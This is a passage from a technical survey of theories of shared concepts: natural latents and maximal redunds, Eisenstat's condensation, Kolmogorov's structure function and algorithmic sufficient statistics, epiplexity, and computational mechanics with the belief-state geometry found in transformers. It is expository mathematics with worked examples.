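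If the three errors on the right are small, whatever else Λ contains is noise with respect to the observables. Alice can therefore replace a sufficiently good noisy concept with a deterministic one and apply the translation theorem to the replacement. With the present constant, however, the errors must be very small for this to work.

### The search for a maximal redund

In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had offered another bounty for a more ambitious result, which would have implied this one. It concerns redunds in the weaker, stochastic sense, in which X₁ and X₂ each give nearly all the information about the latent that the two give together. The question in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* is whether every pair of observables has a maximal redund, a redund Ω that contains nearly everything any other redund reveals about the data. Ω should also be nearly a function of the data, with all its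 errors at most a small multiple of the error ε allowed for the other redunds. A maximal redund would exist even for pairs that have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to use it to compute natural latents and to restate the telephone theorem.

In the exact case, the label of the connected piece is again a maximal redund. For the approximate case, one commenter proposed a counterexample made of n independent noisy bit pairs, with the original bits in X₁ and the copies in X₂. Each original bit is a redund with an error equal to the noise in its copy. A maximal redund would have to contain most of the information in all n bits, so its redundancy error should grow with n while the permitted error stays fixed.

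The commenter did not prove that Ω cannot keep the shared part of each bit while discarding the private part, but this is true for any fixed level of noise. By the intersection axiom, a latent with no redundancy error on a noisy bit pair must be independent of both bits. A latent that nearly determines the original bit must therefore have some minimum error on that pair, and the errors on independent pairs add up. For any multiple of ε the bounty allows, one can choose the noise low enough that Ω must nearly determine every bit, and then choose n large enough that its error exceeds the limit. So the conjecture is false if the multiple must be the same for every pair of observables.

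A weaker version could still be true. The commenter suggested judging a redund by the fraction of its information that is shared, so that a larger redund could contain more private information. Another idea was to consider only variables arranged in sparse hierarchies, because the physical world may be arranged this way. The commenter did not prove either version and doubted that the problem would be easy, since information theorists have long looked for a general measure of redundant information and found only special cases.

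## Condensation: concepts as an efficient way to store information for later questions

A natural latent is a single variable that must account for everything the observables share. In most data, some information is shared by only some of the observables. In a group photograph, for example, the lighting affects every patch, but each face affects only a few. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers models with many latents, each of which can be relevant to only some of the observables, and gives conditions under which two such models must match.

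Eisenstat does this by changing the goal of compression. Shannon's best codes make a file as short as possible, but you usually have to decode the whole file to look anything up. In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski imagines an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a list known in advance. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the only aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Suppose that questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both involve differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained them, the clerk would fetch the explanation twice for a visitor who asked about both. If the explanation were in a separate notebook with both tags, the clerk would fetch it only once.

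### Tags and scores

In the formal theory, the questions are random variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which Eisenstat calls the given variables. A latent variable model has one latent Y(S) for each group S of given variables, though most of these latents can be constant and so take no space to store. The group S serves as the latent's tags, listing the given variables that the latent contributes to. Eisenstat calls this link the contribution relation. Together, the latents that contribute to Xᵢ must determine Xᵢ exactly.

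Someone who asks about a group A needs every latent whose group overlaps A. The simple score is the sum of their entropies. The conditioned score, which matters more, is

score(A) = Σ H(Y(S) | all latents whose groups contain S and more),

where the sum runs over every S that overlaps A. Whenever the clerk fetches a notebook, all the notebooks with the same tags plus others come too, so the narrower notebook can leave out whatever they contain. The score is never below H(X_A), the entropy of the answers. A model is a perfect condensation if its score equals this minimum for every group A.

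Jan Kirchner works through a small example in *Elementary condensation* (2026). A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. This gives four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word choice. The table shows how many bits several ways of storing this information require.

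| Storage | One word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Everything in a single latent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic tagged with all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last arrangement is perfect. The single latent is the best compression of the whole, but you have to read four bits to learn one word. The third row shows why one notebook per question isn't always the best arrangement, provided that visitors can ask several questions at once. One reader of Demski's review had worried that it might be.

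The excess cost has two parts:

score(A) − H(X_A) = factorization error + H(fetched latents | X_A).

The first part is the error of a diagram in which each latent has arrows from all latents with wider tags. The second is the information the fetched latents contain beyond the answers. For a perfect condensation both must be zero for every A, so any single given variable must determine every latent that contributes to it. The topic meets this condition because the word "saw" alone shows that the topic is tools.

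### Why two good condensations must match

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same given variables. Eisenstat's theorem says that, for any group S of those variables, Alice's latents that contribute to every variable in S determine Bob's latents that do the same, and vice versa. Individual latents need not match. For the private bit of word 1, Alice might record 0 for "cat" or "hammer", while Bob records 0 for "cat" or "saw". Neither bit gives any information about the other, but anyone who also knows the topic can convert between them.

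The proof reuses the argument about mediators and redunds. Let R be all of Alice's latents that contribute to both X₁ and X₂. Her condensation is perfect, so X₁ and X₂ each determine R. Bob's latents that contribute to X₁ determine X₁, and therefore R. Likewise, his latents that contribute to X₂ determine R. By Bob's diagram, these two collections are independent given the latents they share, which are those that contribute to both X₁ and X₂. The shared latents are therefore a mediator between the two collections, and R is a redund over the collections. A mediator determines every redund, so Bob's shared latents determine R. For a larger group of variables, you add the others one at a time.

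The errors add up as before. If every score in both models is within ε of its minimum, then Alice's latents for a pair of variables have at most 3ε bits of entropy given Bob's. For a group of k variables the bound is (2k − 1)ε.

This bound is poor for large groups, and the general theorem offers a way round it. Choose a few sets of given variables A₁, …, Aₘ, and consider all of Bob's latents that contribute to at least one variable in every set. Then

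H(R | those latents) ≤ H(R|A₁) + … + H(R|Aₘ) + (m − 1)δ,

where δ limits the dependence that Bob's diagram fails to explain. Using fewer sets gives fewer error terms, but usually lets in more of Bob's latents. The theorem then allows for information that Alice stores in one place and Bob spreads over several neighbouring latents.

### Biased dice in overlapping pairs

Suppose someone has ten dice of unknown bias, throws each pair together 10,000 times, and records only the sums. The 45 pairs give 450,000 sums, which are the given variables. Each die contributes to 90,000 of them, and any two dice have 10,000 in common. A sensible model has one latent for each die's bias, recorded to some fixed precision, and one private latent for each sum.

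This model is far from perfect. If each bias takes 4 bits to record and the biases are mild, answering a question about one sum takes nearly 8 bits more than necessary, because the clerk must fetch two biases and a single sum gives very little information about them. A question about all 450,000 sums requires almost no excess bits, because the sums together determine the biases.

Eisenstat therefore introduced a weaker condition in 2026, almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents and allows small errors in the diagram. One given variable no longer has to determine a latent. Instead, any set containing more than k of the variables that the latent contributes to must nearly determine it. For the dice, k has to be at least 10,000, because you can't work out which die has which bias from the sums of dice 1 and 2 alone.

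To compare Alice's latent for die 1 with Bob's model, let A₁ be the sums of die 1 with dice 2 to 5, and let A₂ be its sums with dice 6 to 10. With enough throws, each set nearly determines the bias of die 1. Suppose Bob's latents are also organized by die, though Alice doesn't know what he recorded in them. His latent for any other die contributes to sums in only one of the two sets, and each private latent contributes to a single sum. Only his latent for die 1 contributes to both sets, so it must nearly determine Alice's latent for die 1.

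Two almost perfect condensations match more closely when their latents are well separated, meaning that different latents contribute to clearly different sets of variables. If both models have this property, Alice's latents should correspond one-to-one with Bob's. If only Bob's model has it, several of Alice's latents may correspond to one of his. Even without it, each latent nearly follows from a small set of latents in the other model. Eisenstat announced these results without giving proofs.

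### Natural latents as a special case

With two given variables the theories almost coincide. Suppose Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂. Tag Λ with both variables, and store X₁ and X₂ in their own private latents. The excess cost of a question about X₁ alone is H(Λ|X₁), which is a redundancy error. For a question about both, it is

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂),

the mediation error plus an amount no larger than the redundancy error. A natural latent with errors of at most ε therefore gives a condensation within 2ε of perfect, and the same construction works for any number of variables. In the other direction, the shared latent of a perfect condensation of two variables is an exact natural latent. The uniqueness of natural latents then follows from Eisenstat's theorem.

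The theories differ when only some of the variables share a piece of information. Suppose there are four words on the same topic, and the last two are also printed in the same colour, red or blue at random. The topic can be inferred from any single word but doesn't explain why the colours match. The topic and colour together explain everything the words share, but the colour can't be inferred from the first word, which is printed in black. The four words therefore have no exact natural latent, but they do have a perfect condensation, with the topic tagged for all four words and the colour for the last two.

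A good condensation also contains many natural latents. For any group of given variables, the set of all latents that contribute to at least two of them is an approximate mediator. This set also satisfies the weak form of redundancy, because the group nearly determines it even when any one variable is left out. The latents that contribute to every variable in the group satisfy the strict form, and they also mediate if smaller subsets of the group share almost no further information.

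However, condensation has stricter requirements than natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell require only that one latent in Bob's model make the observables independent, and Alice can check her own latent without examining the rest of her model. Eisenstat's theorem requires a system of latents with the right tags. That system must also reproduce the given variables exactly, so its private latents have to store all of the variables' noise, including the noise that a natural latent leaves out.

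### Data with no good condensation

Some data, such as the noisy bit pair, cannot be condensed well. Storing the bits separately uses 0.531 more bits than necessary when someone asks about both. Moving X into a shared latent uses 0.469 more bits than necessary when someone asks only about Y. The constant and the copy had these same errors, respectively, as natural latents.

A different obstacle appears when X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin tosses and X₃ records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so any latent that can be determined from either one alone must be constant. Each variable must therefore be stored privately, which takes three bits in total, although the variables together contain only two bits of information. Demski attributes such failures to negative interaction information, which arises when knowing one variable makes two others more dependent.

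When no perfect condensation exists, the best model can depend on which questions people ask. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, and each flip is a given variable. Recording which kind of coin it is takes one bit and reduces the bits needed for each flip from 1 to 0.469. A question about ten flips then takes 5.69 bits instead of 10, but a question about one flip takes 1.469 bits instead of 1. If every question is about a single flip, the best model therefore leaves out the bias. Under perfect condensation, the same model is best for every question.

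### How objective the concepts are

Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, since it suggests a universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat hoped to explain how agents can share concepts without such a representation. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this attitude, because it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

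That set is correct only for a particular choice of given variables, which Alice and Bob must share from the start. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski compares these variables to the readings of scientific instruments. Alice and Bob must agree on which readings exist, but they need not agree on the readings' values or even be able to observe them directly. Dividing experience into variables already requires some concepts, so the theorem can only extend an existing agreement.

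The choice matters even for a coin. In the algorithmic version of the theory, each notebook contains a string of 0s and 1s and is scored by its length. Recording one flip takes a whole bit even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so recording the bias saves nothing. If each given variable is a batch of flips, the bias becomes worth recording. Jeremy Gillen describes the same problem in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, using a long string of bits that are 70% ones. The best model either ignores the 70% or bundles the bits into small groups, which makes questions about single bits take more bits to answer. Gillen credits Eisenstat with a possible fix, in which the widest notebook assigns a probability p to the contents of each of the others. Each of those notebooks is then scored as log₂(1/p) bits, which can be a fraction of a bit.

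Demski also doubts that the information desk is a good model of thinking. It ignores the effort of computing an answer from the notebooks, and the rule for fetching them seems artificial. If a more flexible rule let the clerk fetch a ready-made answer to each combination of questions, the most efficient arrangement would be a separate notebook for every combination, with no shared concepts. Counting storage against an arrangement as well would discourage this, but nobody has worked out the resulting theory. A reader of Demski's review asked how condensation helps with the worry that different kinds of AI may organize information differently. Demski replied that the theorem is some evidence that different minds would organize the same problem similarly, since they provably do under certain conditions. The reader then asked how strong that evidence was, and complained that mathematical theories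 of alignment tend to rest on questionable assumptions and ignore the computation required.

In 2026 Eisenstat began to map out weaker kinds of agreement under the heading "varieties of objectivity". One example is a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by one unit at each step. Alice records its position at the middle of the day, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Bob divides the day at slightly different times. Both models satisfy the independence conditions exactly, but Alice's midday position need not equal anything in the upper levels of Bob's model. A few of Bob's recorded positions from nearby times should still give a fairly good estimate of it. This example has no single correct set of concepts, but anyone can translate between Alice's and Bob's.

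The number of variables can also be a poor measure of how much information they provide. A hundred neighbouring points in a picture reveal less about the shape of an object than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests replacing the threshold k with a rule suited to the data, such as requiring every part of the object to have a measured point nearby. This makes the theory apply more widely, but someone has to choose the rule, and Eisenstat would prefer to derive it from the data.

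### Scores for language models

Eisenstat's paper explains how to recognize a good condensation but gives no method for finding one. Kirchner tried to build condensations from the internal activity of small language models. The given variables were the words at each position in 50,000 short passages. Kirchner extracted candidate concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time; with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most; and with random directions, as a control. Kirchner then turned each feature into a yes-or-no latent and tagged it with the positions whose words it had mutual information with.

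On artificial data with seven planted concepts, each present 15% of the time, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving. It scored best when its features were active 15% of the time, although Kirchner hadn't supplied that figure. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

Principal component analysis scored best on a third task, in which the shared fact was which of 50 words had appeared twice. The sparse autoencoder used each of its four yes-or-no latents to detect a single word, which captures about 0.56 bits of information about the repeated word. Four coarser latents, each active for a fifth of the words, can capture up to 2.9 bits. A good score therefore depends partly on whether the extraction method suits the form of the shared information.

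No method saved much on random passages from the web. Kirchner attributes this to the choice of given variables, since the fifth words of two random passages have no particular role in common. Variables based on grammar might do better. The experiments compared the methods' scores but did not test whether two good condensations contain the same concepts. Kirchner suggests testing this by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their best concepts and tags.

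## Algorithmic sufficient statistics and Kolmogorov's structure function

The main versions of natural latents and condensations are defined relative to a probability distribution. But often we have only one object, such as a genome or an old recording, and don't know what distribution it came from. In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate structure from noise in a single object without using probability.

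Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, explain why one might want this. Suppose 100,000 tosses of a fair coin all come up tails. A method that names a fair coin as the source is right, but a fair coin is a terrible explanation of this string. They ask instead which model fits the string best, whatever produced it.

### Descriptions in two parts

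The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

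K(x) counts structure and noise together. To separate them, describe x in two parts. The first part is a program that lists a finite set S containing x and then halts. The second is the position of x in the list, which takes log₂|S| bits. Up to a constant,

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S|.

If the two sides are nearly equal, S is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x. The set that contains only x always qualifies, but choosing it treats every bit of x as structure. The minimal sufficient statistic is the one with the smallest K(S). In Vereshchagin and Vitányi's example of a record of planetary positions, the first part would contain the law of gravity and the second the details of the observations.

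Kolmogorov's structure function gives the size of the best set available for each number of bits spent on describing it:

h_x(a) = the least log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ a.

A string of 1,000 bits with 100 ones in no discernible pattern can be described by giving the set of all 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones, then the string's index in that set. Describing the set takes little more than the numbers 1,000 and 100, or roughly 20 bits. The set contains about 2^464 strings, so the index takes 464 bits. Fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a description more than 10 bits shorter than 464, so the total of 484 bits is close to the best possible. The survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) uses a similar coin-toss example. The table omits the constant that depends on the programming language.

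| Bits spent on the set, a | A good set | h_x(a) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All strings of 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 20 | Those with exactly 100 ones | 464 | 484 |
| 120 | One of 2^100 equal slices of the previous set | 364 | 484 |
| 484 | x alone | 0 | 484 |

The structure function starts near 1,000 and drops by 536 as soon as there are enough bits to state the number of ones. After that it falls by one for each extra bit, because these bits only move part of the index into the description of the set. The set at the 20-bit corner is the minimal sufficient statistic, and here it agrees with the ordinary sufficient statistic for a coin's bias, the number of ones.

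The two can also differ. Describing the string 0101…01, in which half the bits are ones, by its number of ones and an index takes nearly 1,000 bits more than necessary. The minimal sufficient statistic is the string itself, which has no random part.

### Which curves are possible

For a string x of length n and complexity k, the curve starts no higher than about n and reaches zero at about a = k. The sum a + h_x(a) can never be much below k, because the two parts together describe x, which takes at least about k bits. The curve also falls by at least about one bit for each bit added to a, until it reaches zero, since you can always cut the set in half and use one more bit to specify which half contains x. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that every curve within these limits is the curve of some string, up to an error that depends on log n and on the complexity of the curve. Two strings of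 the same length and complexity can therefore have very different amounts of structure.

At one extreme, a 1,000-bit string of complexity 484 can have a curve that falls by only one bit for each bit added to a until a reaches 484, and then drops to zero. The best set that can be described in 400 bits leaves an index of 600 bits for this string, compared with 84 for the string with 100 ones. No set much simpler than the string itself explains it well. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, call such strings antistochastic. If you erase all but K(x) of the bits in such a string, in any positions, a few extra bits of information are enough to recover the rest.

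An antistochastic string can be constructed by listing every set that would explain a string too well, then taking the first string of length n that is in none of them. Such a string exists because the sets together contain too few strings to include all those of length n. Its complexity is only about k, because the sets can be found by running all programs of up to k bits, given the number of those programs that eventually halt, and that number takes about k bits to write down.

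Gács, Tromp and Vitányi (2001), in *Algorithmic Statistics*, developed the general theory of algorithmic sufficient statistics and connected it to the probabilistic one. They also studied objects whose minimal sufficient statistic is about as complex as the object itself. Such objects exist only because the program for S is required to halt. If the program could list the members of S without ever indicating that the list was complete, "all strings of complexity at most k" would be a simple and nearly perfect explanation of every string of complexity k.

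Such objects are very unlikely to arise by chance. The probability that a randomized program outputs an n-bit string with no good model of complexity α or less is at most 2^(−α), up to a factor that depends on the program and grows only polynomially with n.

A good model S should also make x typical, meaning that even someone who has the set S needs nearly log₂|S| bits to specify x. Typicality alone is too weak a test. If we remove one random string from the set of all 1,000-bit strings, x is as typical of the remaining set as before, but that set takes about 1,000 more bits to describe. Typicality is also uncomputable. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine scientists with competing explanations, who can still compare the total lengths of their two-part descriptions. The minimum description length principle is to minimize this total. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, for any limit on the complexity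 of the set, doing so also makes x about as typical as possible.

### Structure that turns out to be about halting programs

A two-part description of a digitized, scratched recording could put the music and the general character of the scratches in the first part and the exact scratches in the second. If the music were the minimal sufficient statistic, restoring recordings would be a special case of the theory.

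Vereshchagin and Shen discuss this hope and then undermine it. Their construction runs all programs of up to m bits in parallel and lists each new string they output. No general method can determine when the list is complete, since that would solve the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. If Ω_m is the final number of strings, the list can be cut into blocks whose sizes are the powers of two that add up to Ω_m. A list of 13 strings, for example, would have blocks of 8, 4 and 1. Vereshchagin and Shen call the block that contains x a standard description of x.

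For every model of x, some standard description is at least as good, up to logarithmic terms. A standard description of complexity i contains essentially the same information as Ω_i, which is enough to determine which programs of up to about i bits halt. If the structure function drops steeply just before the minimal sufficient statistic, then all minimal sufficient statistics contain this information. Two unrelated musical recordings could therefore have the same "structure", even though it contains nothing about music.

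The objection matters when the structure is large. It does not matter for the string with 100 ones, whose model takes about 20 bits, because the theorem holds only up to errors of a few times log₂ n, which here means a few times 10 bits. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that, up to logarithmic terms, an n-bit string either has a sufficient statistic of complexity at most i or shares at least i bits of information with Ω_n. Random processes almost never produce strings of the second kind. So if a simple random process composed the music, a short description of everything that process could have produced is almost certainly a sufficient statistic, and the index then encodes the tune as well as the scratches.

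### Attempts to exclude the unnatural models

One reply is to allow only certain kinds of sets. If noise flips some bits of a signal, a natural choice is a Hamming ball, which contains all strings that differ from a central string in at most r places. Much of the theory still holds, but the error in the theorem about possible curves grows from the order of log n to the order of √(n log n). For a million bits, that is an increase from 20 to about 4,500, ignoring constants. Some strings with an excellent simple model have no Hamming ball that models them well. You also have to know in advance that the noise flips bits, and the theory was meant to work without such knowledge.

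Vereshchagin and Shen also discuss strong models. A set S is a strong model of x if a short program computes S from x and also halts on every other input. The set of strings with 100 ones is a strong model of each of its members, because a program can count the ones in any string. Essentially, strong models come from a simple rule that sorts strings into non-overlapping classes. The blocks in the list of program outputs often aren't strong models, because a program that looks for the block containing a given string may wait forever for the string to appear.

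Alexey Milovanov proved that some strings have a good strong model even though none of their standard descriptions with similar parameters is strong. Other strings, called "strange", have good models but no comparably good strong ones. Requiring models to be strong therefore rules out some unnatural models, but it also leaves strange strings without a good one.

Moshe Koppel's sophistication measures structure by replacing the set with a program P that halts on every input, and the index with an input D for which P outputs x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest P for which the combined length of P and D is within c bits of the length of x's shortest description. A random string and a string of zeros both have low sophistication. But the possible outputs of P form a set, as Vereshchagin and Shen point out, so the halting objection still applies. Koppel requires the program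 that computes the data from the model to halt on every input, whereas the definition of a strong model requires this of the program that computes the model from the data.

The blocks also take astronomically long to generate, so a limit on computing time would exclude them. Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity as the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Among programs that compute a probability for each possible value of the data X within a time limit, choose the program P that minimizes

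|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length |P| of the chosen program is the epiplexity, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks like noise to this observer. The formula averages over X, so it again depends on a probability distribution and does not answer Kolmogorov's original question about a single object.

For example, a cryptographic generator can expand a random 128-bit key into a million bits. Their Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few hundred bits plus a constant, but an observer who cannot search through all the keys sees noise with almost no structure. By contrast, the rules of chess are short, and a deterministic program that plays against itself adds almost no information in Kolmogorov's sense, yet a learner with limited time can find a lot of structure in the games. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar argument about a simulator of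 market crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices has a lot of structure to learn, but the epiplexity of the prices can collapse if the model is given the simulator's code.

This fits the situation of machine learning systems better than Kolmogorov's measure does. It also makes structure depend on the observer's computing power, so observers with different amounts of it may disagree about how much of the same data is structure.

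### Natural latents built from programs

Comparing strings that share the same structure but have different noise can help to separate the structure from the noise. Wentworth and Lorell make this kind of comparison in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, using program length instead of probability. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealized reasoner that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. In their story, one inductor points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender, also an inductor, brings what the customer expected, although one example is far too little to teach anyone a category.

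Let x₁, …, xₙ be strings and T a computer that takes two inputs. A string Λ is a mediator if there are strings φ₁, …, φₙ such that T(Λ, φᵢ) = xᵢ for every i, and the total length of Λ and all the φᵢ is within ε bits of the minimum. A string Λ′ is a redund if, for each xᵢ separately, there is a φᵢ′ such that T(Λ′, φᵢ′) = xᵢ, and Λ′ and φᵢ′ together are within ε′ bits of the shortest such description of xᵢ alone. Then

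K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x₁, …, xₙ)),

where K(Λ′|Λ) is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, and O allows for a constant factor. If two strings are each both a mediator and a redund, a short program converts either into the other.

The proof follows the same steps as the probabilistic one. The error of a diagram is now

Σ K(Xᵢ|parents of Xᵢ) − K(X₁, …, Xₙ),

and the steps cost additional logarithmic terms because programs sometimes need to be told the lengths of strings.

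Suppose a tune is an incompressible string of 10,000 bits, and two recordings each consist of the tune followed by 5,000 bits of their own noise. The shortest description of both recordings takes about 20,000 bits because it includes the tune only once. Each recording alone takes 15,000 bits to describe, and that description can also start with the tune. The tune is therefore a natural latent. A single recording by itself is a random string of 15,000 bits, so its minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all strings of that length.

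If the noise instead flips each bit of the tune with probability 0.1, the tune is no longer a natural latent. Each recording is then a random string that takes about 10,000 bits to describe directly, but about 14,700 to describe as the tune plus a list of flips. The noisy bit pair has the same problem.

A reviewer of the post wanted rigorous examples of such latents, and guessed that one could make them by feeding random inputs to a complicated program that always halts. This works only if each output reveals the program. If the program uses a random key to decide which bits of its input to flip, the outputs are unrelated random strings that contain no information about the key.

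To derive categories, Wentworth and Lorell imagine eight drinks. Drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 have one natural latent, drinks 3 and 4 another, and drinks 6 and 8 a third, while drinks from different groups share no information. The customer and the bartender will find the same groups, because both must put drinks that share information together and keep unrelated drinks apart. By the theorem, their latents for each group match. The bartender can make a new drink from a group's latent and fresh noise, and it will be the kind the customer expected.

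Real drinks are rarely so distinct, since beer and wine both contain alcohol. Wentworth and Lorell answer that both inductors already have background knowledge, which removes much of what all drinks share. They also assume that both inductors see the same drinks and already divide the world into individual drinks, which they call their "most egregious simplification". The reviewer added that people's values affect which categories are useful, and the theorem does not reflect this.

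### What program length gains and costs

The program-length version is more robust to the small disagreements about predictions that can break the probabilistic theorem. In the channel example from *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Alice is almost certain that the output copies a million-bit input, Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2^(−50). Alice's natural latent contains a million bits, while Bob's is empty.

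With program length, Alice and Bob both look at the actual input and output. If these are identical, Bob needs at most about 50 extra bits to say that his unlikely hypothesis was true, and the shared string is then a good natural latent for him too. If the input and output are unrelated, the latent is empty for both. Different expectations add a fixed number of bits to the error, however long the strings are. The drawback is that they must have observed the same strings, whereas the probabilistic theorem requires only that they make the same predictions.

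Differences between their computers can be treated the same way. Wentworth and Lorell suggest adding the number of bits needed to simulate one machine on the other to the errors ε and ε′. This number is constant but can be enormous. If simulating an AI system's machine on a human's takes a billion bits, the theorem guarantees nothing about a concept of 10,000 bits.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Real minds can only use the shortest description they have found so far, usually without knowing whether a shorter one exists. Even when a short program translates Alice's latent into Bob's, it may take far too long to run.

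The usual replies to these two problems are that inductors with different machines converge in their predictions as they see more data, and that the ideal inductor has computable approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge. Any two real minds would have to rely on such approximations, so the convergence of ideal inductors does not show that the predictions of real minds would converge.

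## Causal states and the geometry of beliefs inside transformers

Kolmogorov's theory starts from a finished string, but most minds receive data as a continuing stream and have to decide which parts of the past to remember. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that James Crutchfield and Karl Young founded in 1989, describes how to make that choice optimally. Since 2024, researchers have used it to predict the geometry of activity inside neural networks, so it is one of the few theories in this field that people have tested on trained systems.

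### What a perfect predictor must remember

Take a process that emits one symbol after another. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same prediction of the future:

P(future | past) = P(future | past′) for every possible future.

Independent tosses of a fair coin have a single causal state, because every past leads to the same predictions. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has two. The ε-machine (epsilon-machine) of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them as each symbol appears. The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, because two pasts that lead to the same predictions still do so after you add the same symbol to both.

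Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the causal state is the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future. It is sufficient because all pasts in the same causal state give the same prediction. To see why it is minimal, let R be any other summary of the past that predicts equally well. If one value of R covered pasts from two causal states, its prediction would mix two different distributions. A mixture has more entropy than its parts have on average, so R would predict worse. Each value of R must therefore lie inside one causal state, apart from pasts with total probability zero, so you can compute the causal state from R.

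So no equally good summary has lower entropy than the causal states, and any that has the same finite entropy is a relabelling of them. This entropy, called the statistical complexity of the process, is the number of bits about the past that a perfect predictor has to keep. The result assumes that the task is to predict futures of every length, and predicting only the next symbol can often require fewer bits.

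The term "causal state" can be misleading. As *Causal blankets* (2020) explains, you can use these states to predict the effect of an intervention only if you observe the whole system. For example, the causal states of a series of barometer readings help predict storms, but moving the needle by hand won't change the weather.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A hidden Markov model describes a process by a hidden state that changes at random and emits symbols as it does so. An observer who knows the model but can't see the hidden state has a belief state, a probability for each hidden state. Write the belief as a row of numbers η, and let T(x) be the table of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. After the observer sees x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

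η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are the three positions in the cycle, and at first each has probability 1/3. The first symbol is therefore the fixed 0 with probability 1/3, and a random bit that happens to be 0 with probability 1/6. If a 0 appears, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random bit, so the probability is now 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does.

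| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random bit next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 00 or 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The seven possible beliefs are the centre, three points on the edges and the three corners. The observer has reached a corner after two symbols with probability 2/3, and always after three, and from then on moves from corner to corner. The corners are the causal states of the process.

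Three beliefs in the table give the same 50% chance that the next symbol is 0, but different chances that the symbol after that is 0: 1/2 at the start, 1/4 after 10 and 1 after 01. An observer who remembered only the next-symbol prediction would make avoidable mistakes one step later.

### The fractal experiment

Shai and colleagues asked whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, represents such beliefs when it is trained only to predict the next symbol. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

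Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step the hidden state either stays the same or moves to one of the other two, and then emits any of the three symbols, with one symbol favoured in each state. No sequence of symbols reveals the hidden state for certain, so the beliefs never reach the corners. The infinitely many beliefs form a fractal, a pattern made of smaller, distorted copies of itself.

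The trained network's residual stream had 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues recorded them for every input and used linear regression to find the best-fitting map from these numbers to the correct beliefs. This map can rotate, stretch and flatten the data but cannot bend it. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional projection of the activity, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale where probabilities run from 0 to 1.

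The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the regression place every point near the centre of the triangle, so regression alone does not produce the fractal.

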